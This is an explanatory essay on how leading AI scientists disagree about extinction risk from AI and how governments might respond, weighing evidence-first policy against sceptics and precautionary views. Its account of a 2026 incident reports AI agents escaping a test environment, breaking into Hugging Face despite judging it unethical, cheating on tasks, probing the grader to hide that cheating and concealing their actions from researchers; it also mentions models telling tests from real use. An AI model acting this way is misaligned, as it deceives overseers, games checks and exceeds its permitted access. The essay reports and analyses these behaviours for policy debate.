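# Public disagreement among leading AI scientists and how governments respond to it

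## Who disagrees, about what, and how the dispute became public

Since 2023, some of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence (AI) have warned governments that it could wipe out humanity, while others of equal standing have told the same governments that this is science fiction. Few officials can check the technical arguments themselves, and governments cannot wait for the scientists to agree, because companies keep releasing more capable systems. How governments use the advice depends partly on who gives it.

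### The six scientists

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. This technique, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on data, underlies nearly all of today's AI. Of the three, only LeCun is not deeply concerned about the result, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

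Hinton worked at Google for a decade, left in 2023 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports his latest statement, from the third week of November 2026. Asked whether AI might really exterminate mankind, Hinton saw "a significant chance of that" and wanted development to slow down.

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (24 November 2026). On 23 September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that the dangers of AI are "real and imminent", although he granted that the future "remains uncertain and debated" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Canada and Germany gave CAN$300 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025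 to build trustworthy AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, before he founded AMI Labs. On 1 October 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Eleven days later, in Seoul, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

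Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the textbook that much of the field learned from, sides with Hinton and Bengio. In June 2026 he warned that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German news item *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). His most recent statement, from early October, concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. It came after OpenAI decided to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests, and The Information published it under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

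Andrew Ng helped start Google Brain, an early deep-learning group, and the online-course company Coursera. In an interview on 17 September 2026, he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

Fei-Fei Li's position is harder to classify. She built ImageNet, the database of labelled pictures that helped set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and co-founded Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. She has been chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD since November 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*). Her last known remarks on extinction are from an August 2026 Bloomberg interview, summarised by the Chinese journalist 小小 (2026) in *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*. Li objected that Silicon Valley's extreme talk of extinction draws attention away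 from real policy work. She was criticising the debate more than estimating the danger, a difference that people who list her with LeCun and Ng tend to miss.

### From May 2023 to the end of 2026

As recently as 2022, Hinton and LeCun were on the same side, defending deep learning against critics who thought it had "hit a wall". At the start of May 2023, Hinton left Google to speak freely. He had changed his mind about how well the systems he had spent his career studying could reason, and he told a conference that "smart things can outsmart us". *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Bengio declared himself "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. Bengio had already joined a call for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model.

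Others in the field objected at once. Aidan Gomez, who had co-invented the transformer (the network design behind ChatGPT) and ran an AI company, told O'Brien that the fears were detached from what the systems could do. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and abuse that AI was already causing. The White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies that same week, and European legislators sped up their work on AI rules.

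At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were among the signatories. The statement put existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, on the public agenda. It gave no probability or date and proposed no law, which made it easy to sign. For the same reason, a signature is little evidence of how large the signatory thinks the danger is or what they want governments to do.

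Ng (2023) answered a week later in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*. He could not see how AI would cause extinction, but he felt obliged to keep an open mind because he highly respected some of the people who believed it could. By that autumn the four men were arguing on social media, and Ng had accused large technology companies of "lying" about some of the risks to shut out competitors. VentureBeat reported that LeCun thought some of the worried executives were sincere but wrong. He and Ng also posted party photographs with Hinton to show that they were all still friends.

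The argument moved into lawmaking in 2024, when all six took sides over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. It intensified again in 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. In September, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning of human extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that leading figures then backed the warning. Hinton briefed US senators within days, and Ng gave his "science fiction" interview the day after the briefing.

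### Five questions that travel as one

The dispute covers at least five questions, though people usually describe it as one, whether AI will kill everyone. Answering one does not settle the others.

The scientists disagree first about how capable AI will become. LeCun told his audience in Seoul that present systems, outside mathematics and software, mostly replay knowledge that people have already gathered. He said that they understand the physical world poorly, and that no all-powerful machine will appear overnight because progress comes gradually and field by field. Hinton, by contrast, told Kennedy that AI is close to "recursive self improvement", the stage at which systems develop their own successors without human help. A system that is strong only in mathematics and software, the two fields LeCun excepted, might still speed up its own development, because those fields make up much of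 AI research.

Whether such a system could escape human control is a separate question. Hinton's argument is based on subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself in pursuing the goal it was given. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, retells his example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately clever AI might decide to get rid of people. A cleverer one would realise that nobody meant that, but it could still take control and try to keep itself running, because both help with almost any task.

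Russell reaches a similar conclusion by considering the instructions people give machines. In what he calls the standard model of AI, a person fixes an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This worked for laboratory robots with few options, but with powerful systems in the open world it leads to the problem of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell therefore considers perfectly aligned machines unattainable, according to a Ukrainian account of the October interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026).

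The Hugging Face attack has done little to settle this question, even though both sides are working from the same facts. Hinton stressed that the agents, told to find a way to exploit a software flaw, worked out how to collaborate and then hid what they had done from the researchers. Bengio described the year's incidents to the Security Council as agents acting against instructions. LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", inside enclosures that were "leaky and horribly designed". Each side can fit the attack into what it already believed. LeCun thinks bad engineering caused it and better engineering will fix it, while Hinton and Bengio see the agents' behaviour itself as a warning.

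Some of the scientists have estimated what is informally called P(doom), the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. Hinton has called a 10% chance within a decade "not unreasonable", according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. That is a million times Ng's figure, for a period one tenth as long. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) gives a figure of about 50%, with smarter-than-human AI as the cause. These figures are personal judgements, not the results of calculations that somebody else could repeat, and they are directly comparable only if they refer to the same event and the same span of years.

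Scientists who disagree about AI risk often have different events in mind. Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, whether or not humanity survives. A terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon might cause a catastrophe without threatening the species. Bengio named that kind of misuse alongside loss of control and the concentration of power, and a listener can take misuse seriously while doubting loss of control. European legislators covered both in the EU's AI Act, where, as Constantin observed, one recital lists easier access to weapons and accidents in critical sectors together with loss of control and models that copy themselves.

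How soon a danger might arrive is a separate question from how large it is, because a large danger fifty years away leaves time for research, and a modest one next year may not. Hinton told reporters after the Senate briefing that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

The scientists also disagree about what governments should do. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aviation, and to require liability insurance and reports of security incidents. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel. Ng's greatest fear in 2023 was that talk of extinction would help lobbyists pass rules that crush open-source development. Open source in AI usually means open weights, where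 the developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run the model and change it. A licensing rule that suits a company with a closed product may be impossible for an open-weights developer to satisfy, because nobody can recall a published file. LeCun opposes a slowdown but evidently not safety standards as such, since he told the Seoul meeting that AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft once proper standards were in place.

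### Why an official cannot simply ask an expert

Experts can fail to give a clear answer because they are all unsure or because they confidently disagree, and officials easily confuse the two. Suppose that two engineers inspect a dam in one town, and both say they cannot tell whether it will hold and put the chance of failure at 50%. In the next town, one engineer says 95% and the other 5%. The average is the same, but the engineers in the first town agree about how much is known, and the mayor needs better measurements. In the second town, at least one engineer is badly mistaken, and the mayor has reason to ask what each has seen that the other has not, or what each assumes. Hinton and LeCun present governments with this second kind of conflict. Bengio's remark that the future is "uncertain and debated" allows for both uncertainty and disagreement at once, which is probably right for the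 field as a whole.

An official who cannot judge the science usually relies on the adviser's credentials and on whether other qualified people agree. Credentials do not distinguish Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who won the same prize for the same body of work. The prize also recognizes their skill at building neural networks, which is different from knowing what society will do with them. Qualified people also disagree. The prizewinners split two to one and the six split closer to three to three, so the result depends on whom the official invites. Surveys of the wider field give a better count but have their own difficulties.

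When two equally trusted scientists disagree publicly, their statements can cancel each other out. For example, an official might start with a 10% belief that the danger is serious, and think an eminent scientist would sound the alarm with probability 0.8 if it were serious and 0.2 if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, Hinton's warning would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2, or four, and raise the official's belief to about 31%. If the official considers LeCun equally reliable, his reassurance would then divide the odds by four and return the belief to 10%.

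This calculation is crude, because it treats the two scientists as independent witnesses and ignores their reasons. But a hurried official may miss that when the two opinions cancel, the estimate returns to the initial one in ten, not to zero. Scientific standing, even a Turing Award, doesn't settle what the official should do then.

A government can respond to this split in three ways. It can treat the disagreement as real uncertainty and concentrate on gathering evidence before it commits to a policy. It can set the risk aside, reasoning that costly rules aren't justified while the best scientists dispute whether the danger exists. Or it can hedge, and pay for some protection now against a disaster that some leading scientists consider possible.

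## The case for treating the split as real uncertainty and gathering evidence first

When the best-informed people in a field disagree, one reasonable inference is that the science is unsettled and that a law written now may target the wrong danger. Seventeen researchers argued this in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al.) in September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. They pointed out that their field did not agree on which risks to prioritize, whether or when those risks would arrive, or who should be responsible for them. They concluded that if governments want "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

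They did not define "highly committal", but the term would presumably cover a ban or a licensing scheme and probably not a duty to publish test results. They did not dismiss the extinction warnings, and listed extreme risks, along with scams and discrimination, among the subjects that need study. They also thought that much more powerful and risky models were likely to appear soon. LeCun and Ng, by contrast, consider the extinction question largely answered.

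Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen, has taken the argument to larger audiences. In December 2024 she told the UN Security Council that much remained to be understood about the scale and impact of even known risks such as disinformation, and asked for a global research agenda to fill the gaps (Li, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, 2024). Two months later, before an AI summit in Paris, she said policy should be based on "science, not science fiction" and should ignore grand futures, "whether utopia or apocalypse" (Kowatek, *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’*, 2025). The slogan goes further than the briefing. If nobody yet knows how large the risks are, we can't tell which scenarios are far-fetched, and an official who quotes the slogan to dismiss extinction has stopped treating it as uncertain.

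Her most recent remarks are closer to the briefing. In September 2026 she told Bloomberg that companies should not be the only judges of their own systems' safety, and that independent bodies and universities should help set the benchmarks. According to the Chinese journalist 箫雨 (2026) in *李飞飞谈AI安全*, she said that whether AI threatens human survival depends on how people choose to develop, govern and use it.

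### Which facts are missing

Officials would need much of their evidence to be about marginal risk, which is the risk an AI model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Suppose that two in every 1,000 people who tried to make a dangerous pathogen would succeed with a search engine and textbooks. If three would succeed with a model's help, the marginal risk is one extra success per 1,000 attempts. If 40 would succeed, the marginal risk is 38 extra successes. One extra success might justify stricter checks on companies that sell biological materials, which would stop attackers whether or not they used AI, while 38 might justify keeping the model off the market.

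Nobody has a reliable figure of this kind. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a joint assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that it is still difficult to tell how much material obstacles hold back people who want biological or chemical weapons. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control for good, though these systems were improving in relevant areas.

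Even the existing rules rest on thin evidence. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI both used compute thresholds, which place extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues found "no solid evidence" behind the numbers chosen.

### Who holds the evidence

Governments cannot easily find these things out for themselves. Developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, safety problems and internal test results. They also have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Outside scientists cannot simply repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues calculated that if costs keep growing at their recent rate of about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion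 by 2027.

Even with full access, tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do afterwards. In one experiment described in the report, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability.

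Critics of the evidence-first view object mainly that the companies control the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get. If regulators may act only on strong evidence, and the regulated companies hold most of it, the companies can strongly influence when regulation becomes possible. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. They add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents can surface in court. Some of the evidence will therefore never exist unless companies are required to record it.

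A high bar for evidence also favours inaction when tests are inconclusive. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A government that demanded strong evidence of danger could hardly have ordered those safeguards, since the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous.

Casper and colleagues also distrust some of the motives. They quote three unattributed statements that there is too little evidence to act, and invite readers to guess the sources. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. They also found that five of the 2024 proposal's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, among them Li, a co-founder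 of the start-up World Labs, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta. A note added to the proposal that October acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Li's stake has since grown. AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, according to 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026).

Critics had noticed something similar in 2024, when Transformer remarked that many of the people demanding evidence-based policy already doubted that AI could be catastrophic. A conflict of interest is a reason to check whether people without it accept the argument, but it does not make the argument wrong. Casper and colleagues, who are among the argument's strongest critics, accept part of it, agreeing that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules on what developers may do with their systems.

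### Why a wrong rule is hard to undo

The case for patience also depends on how much harm mistakes could do. Bommasani and colleagues warned that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Li told the Paris summit that sensational talk about AI "results in misleading policies", according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers not to let sci-fi sensationalism shape AI rules*. Neither gave an example of such an AI law.

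Compute thresholds come closest to supplying one. Legislators chose them when developers improved models mainly by training with more computing power. Since then, developers have made large gains by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, a technique called inference-time scaling, so a model can now become more capable without crossing the training threshold. A major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, and a legislature that picked the wrong quantity may need years to replace it. Meanwhile, companies build their compliance departments around the old one.

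Some rules are easier to undo than others, however. Biden's order lasted fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president can cancel an executive order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes a new majority, though a legislature can write an expiry date into it. Casper and colleagues add that a badly chosen threshold matters much less when crossing it only obliges a company to register its model. At worst, some companies then fill in unnecessary forms. Some decisions not to regulate are also irreversible, such as letting a developer publish open weights.

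### Why disclosure helps whoever is right

Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted more transparency. They suggested a registry of capable models, and asked researchers to work out what developers should report about training data, test results and incidents such as the theft of a model. Governments can require disclosure without first settling the scientific dispute. Suppose companies had to report every case in which an AI agent left its test environment. Officials could then follow the record even if they couldn't judge between LeCun's and Hinton's theories. If LeCun is right that bad engineering causes the escapes, they should become rare as the test environments improve. If Hinton is right to blame the agents' own behaviour, escapes should continue even from well-built environments as the agents become more capable.

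The record is worth collecting only if something in it could change what the government does. Bommasani and colleagues proposed working out in advance what those changes might be, with a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses. People who disagree about how likely a development is may still agree on what to do if it happens.

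Casper and colleagues want much of the same information, and they want governments to require it at once. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that ignorance may justify delaying substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

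Companies may object that the paperwork is a burden and that their reports will later be used to justify restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers had already promised to do the most burdensome parts voluntarily. That is less reassuring for smaller developers who promised nothing, unless the rules exempt them. Casper and colleagues have a stronger answer to the second objection, which is that if the reports persuade a legislature to go further, it will have based its policy on evidence.

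The two groups have since moved closer together. In July 2025, Bommasani, Li and many of the same co-authors recommended in *Science* that governments require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also conceded that tobacco companies had used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. California has since made some disclosure compulsory, after a group co-led by Li advised the governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

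According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, the *Science* article also called for governments to help scientists reach a consensus, which could include agreement on what remains uncertain. Even with only that limited agreement, officials would know which research to fund.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but collecting and assessing evidence about their effects takes time. Policymakers who act too early risk adopting ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. The report recommends no policy. Bommasani and Casper belonged to its writing group, and Hinton and Russell were among its senior advisers, so people who would resolve the dilemma differently worked on the same description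 of it.

Supporters of the evidence-first view reply that governments can shorten the wait by paying for research, requiring tests and collecting incident reports. The report found that China, the EU and the United States had begun to do some of this. But more testing helps only as far as test results match real behaviour, and the gap between them is a serious weakness. Casper and colleagues would instead have governments adopt process rules now and substantive rules when the evidence allows.

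A harder objection is that conclusive evidence of extinction risk could never arrive in time, because only the extinction itself would be conclusive. A clean record also proves little. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings. The evidence-first side can fairly answer that without any standard of proof, any imaginable disaster would justify any rule. A standard based on early signs of danger that tests and incident reports can detect would address both concerns.

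### What would show that waiting was wrong

Bommasani and colleagues asked for an early warning system and "predefined red lines", which implies that the wait for evidence must end at some point. They did not propose where to draw the lines.

One test of waiting for evidence is whether warnings arrive early enough to act on. Suppose that a model fails an evaluation of whether it can carry out a major cyberattack unaided, that its successor passes nine months later, and that a law restricting such models takes two years. Waiting to start on the law would be a mistake, even if nobody had yet been hurt, because the warning would give the government less time than it needed. Bengio and colleagues describe similar conditions, in which the best systems improve from month to month and major laws take years. This counts against waiting to draft any rule that would take years to pass. Legislators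 could write such a rule in advance and have it take effect when a model crosses a red line.

Internal company records could also show that governments were wrong to wait, because the evidence they were waiting for already existed. After a serious accident, investigators might find that a developer's own tests had found signs of the danger months earlier and that no law had required the developer to tell anyone.

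These tests work only if people accept them beforehand. Hinton and LeCun had not agreed on any before the Hugging Face attack. If governments record escapes and find fewer as the enclosures improve, that would be evidence that holding off on stricter rules was right.

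## The case for setting the extinction warnings aside

LeCun and Ng think governments already know enough to leave extinction off the agenda and work on dangers that somebody can describe and fix. Part of their case is about machines and how engineers make them safe. The rest is about the harm that rules written out of fear would do, and an official could accept that part while doubting the first.

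### LeCun's engineering argument

LeCun says present AI systems understand the physical world poorly because they rely on recorded information. A child who sees a glass sliding towards the edge of a table knows it will fall. 박 reported that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that robots will need an entirely new kind of AI, one that makes such predictions, before they can do tasks they weren't trained for. His company is building these "world models" for industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. If he is right, enlarging present models will not produce a machine capable of taking over, because such a machine would need a design that does not exist yet.

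LeCun also expects that design to arrive in stages, which is why he compares AI with jet aircraft. Engineers made jets safe by building them, studying how they failed and correcting the faults, without proving in advance that they would be safe. He sees the same method at work in language models, which developers can fine-tune, or train further, not to give dangerous answers.

The method depends on early failures being small. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a critical survey of the sceptics' arguments, discusses the same assumption in a 2019 interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah. He argued that systems will probably fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that could end humanity, and that people will learn from the lesser failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how fast capabilities will rise, and that even a gradual rise might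 take only ten or twenty years. Investigators can also learn from a plane crash because they were not on board, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that ended humanity. LeCun's best reply is that no machine will go from harmless to all-powerful in one step, so there will be many survivable failures first.

### The escapes of 2026

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with AI agents, which he called "totally preventable". Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, agrees. He works full-time for a French public research institute, not an AI company. He told Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026) that OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" in which it let its agents do anything. He added that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get.

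The details support their argument about prevention. According to *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter The Batch, around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents discovered they could leave one another messages in the folder names of an internal software service, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face traced most of the agents' 17,600 actions in its systems to faulty test set-ups and monitoring. OpenAI said monitors that follow a model's reasoning would have flagged the break-in more than a day ahead, but it had not used them in these tests.

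LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people asked of them fits the details less well. Their task was to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised the intrusion as out of bounds and unethical, and went ahead. Most agents had already got the right answers by cheating, and wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could hide the cheating. OpenAI partly blamed training that had reinforced cheating. That is an engineering fault too, but a stronger enclosure would only contain agents that cheat, and developers would still have to train the habit out of them.

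Weak security can also be a reason for alarm. Forlini noted that in the week of LeCun's interview, an OpenAI safety researcher named it as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". Governments also have to consider whether companies will actually do what LeCun says competent engineers could do. OpenAI had a working monitor but left it off.

### What sceptics said AI could not do

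Some of the sceptics' claims about the limits of AI have not lasted long. Capacity reported that LeCun told Axios in spring 2026 that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" and that human-level AI was not coming soon. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The problem is whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. By October, LeCun was making an exception for mathematics and software.

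He could still say that the agents drew on human work. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent most of a year on the problem with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. The Batch reported that Buckmaster suspects OpenAI's model learned from their drafts. OpenAI denies that the pair's recent prompts had any influence. But the two had published proofs only for related equations, so the agents must have contributed a good deal themselves.

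LeCun also reminded Axios that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too early. He is right, and this history is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it does not show that today's forecasters are wrong. In mathematics, the cautious forecast failed in 2026, although a proof about fluids does not affect his claim about the physical world.

### Ng's missing route

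Ng complains that people who warn of extinction do not say how it would happen. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) objected that a much-reported statement had likened AI to nuclear weapons without any credible reason. He wrote that AI helps people make better decisions, whereas nuclear weapons blow up cities. If nobody can describe how a disaster would unfold, lawmakers cannot tell whether a particular law would prevent it.

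Malo Bourgon, another witness at the forum, tried to answer. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and he argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general systems (Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Hinton's account of subgoals likewise explains why a machine might try to take control, but not how it would then kill eight billion people, which is the part Ng finds missing.

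Ng also tried to persuade ChatGPT to "kill us all" and failed, as Thubron reported in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*. The test was some evidence about a 2023 chatbot, but it is little evidence about agents that, less than three years later, broke into a company nobody had told them to attack.

The most careful attempt to trace how AI could cause human extinction comes from other sceptics. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, examines what a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any mental task, would need to wipe out humanity. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. The other three are academics at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, so they have no AI company to defend and know the opposing case well.

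They reason that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, they argue, because people supply its energy, chips and cables. It could do without people only if somebody had automated the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. It could not hunt people unless it controlled weapons of mass destruction, and its effect on the climate depends on what people build. Each of these developments would be a "checkpoint", where people could see the danger growing and step in. They accept that a superintelligent AI might trick people into building or launching things for it, and they propose to address this by working on the manipulation that AI already makes possible.

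This is a good argument against sudden extinction, but a much weaker one against loss of control. A machine that needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, as farmers do with cattle, but humanity could still lose its prospects permanently. The checkpoints also work only if somebody is watching and prepared to stop. Companies automate chip factories to save money, and no single factory would look like the moment to intervene.

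Jordan disputes an earlier step in the argument, the arrival of superintelligence. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain works, that engineers can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that the copies can combine what they learn until their abilities grow exponentially. Jordan told Cerf that none of these steps is credible. The copying, at least, is routine, since OpenAI ran its 1,200 agents on unreleased models and the agents divided work among themselves. No one knows whether such pooling could ever produce superintelligence.

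### Who gains from the fear

Ng's main policy argument is about regulatory capture, which happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves. He told the senators that large companies have an interest in "hyping up fear" so that governments will require licences or burdensome reports, which would "pull up the ladder" behind those companies (Ng). If complying with a licence cost $5 million a year, a company earning $10 billion a year would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up earning $10 million would spend half, and a volunteer project that gives its model away could not pay.

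According to Constantin, Ng repeated the charge in September 2026, saying the industry was stoking fear to get publicity and shape regulation. Jordan calls the companies' appeals for regulation "theater". He suspects they want to control how governments regulate them, and that once they answer to shareholders, they will explain missed targets by saying they were busy saving humanity.

The risk of regulatory capture is a sound reason to object to a badly drafted rule. Legislators can address much of this risk by exempting small developers, although published model weights raise a separate problem. But the risk of capture has no bearing on whether the danger exists, because a company can profit from a true warning. Alexander (2026) adds in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no ties to the large companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings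 before they had companies.

The people who dismiss the danger also have interests. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and accused other AI leaders of "ulterior reasons" for their warnings (Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Nvidia sells AI chips, and a slowdown would reduce its sales. LeCun describes the limits of language models, and his company offers an alternative to them. Ng invests in AI start-ups. An official who discounted everyone with a stake would be left with people such as Jordan and Hinton, who disagree as sharply as the executives do.

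### What the warnings might crowd out

Governments can pass only so many laws a year. Richards and colleagues argue that making extinction a global priority would take time and money from work on surveillance, biased decisions and AI's effect on workers, all harms that researchers have already documented. In their view, work on present harms such as manipulation also makes a later catastrophe less likely, while work on a hypothetical superintelligence may do nothing for people hurt by today's systems. After the September resignation at Anthropic, Albergotti (2026) similarly warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that blind belief in the extinction warnings means missing real economic and social upheaval.

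In 2023, Ng suspected that large technology companies would benefit from the distraction of extinction warnings. He wrote in *Existential Risk?* that regulators busy stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons would not be passing privacy or antitrust rules that might hurt those companies' profits.

How much the extinction warnings crowd out other concerns about AI is a factual question, and the examples that Richards and colleagues give are hypothetical. For instance, they suggest that limits on publishing models, meant to stop a runaway AI, could weaken efforts to make AI systems transparent. The EU's AI Act covers both loss of control and the engineering risks Ng wants to prioritise, so a legislature can address both in one law, though the regulator may not have enough staff to enforce both.

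### Does a law need a scientific consensus?

Costly rules take money and freedom from people who may not share the fear behind them. In a democracy, those who want such rules normally have to persuade others first, and scientists who warn of extinction have not yet persuaded many of their own colleagues. This is the best form of the argument that without a consensus there is no mandate for such rules. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was similarly cautious in 2023, when she told US senators that claims about AI developers "playing God" were misleading (Omaar 2023, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*).

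Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the reasoning applies however unlikely the event is. They conclude that, with opinions so divided, such a calculation cannot justify making extinction a priority. They add that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable, even though one could also end humanity.

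Astronomers know that the probability of an asteroid strike is low because they can count old craters and track large objects in space. Nobody has measured anything similar for AI. Pascal's wager is a good warning about relying on minute probabilities, but scientists disagree about whether the probability of extinction from AI is minute. Bengio has said that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable (Fortune (2025)).

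Disagreement is not evidence of safety either. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy list "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" among the sceptics' typical errors. Suppose an official is 99% sure that Ng is right to put the chance of extinction at one in 10 million, and sees a 1% chance that Hinton's figure of 10% is right. The official's estimate is then about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Ng's. The official would have to be almost certain that Hinton is wrong to get close to Ng's number, and a split among leading scientists is a poor reason for that much certainty.

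A sceptic can reply that this arithmetic gives power to any eminent person who names a large number. That is fair, so officials should ask for the reasons behind a figure before giving it any weight. How much agreement they need, like how much evidence, depends on the rule. A ban on large models requires far more agreement than a duty to report escaped agents.

### A scientist's claim and a politician's excuse

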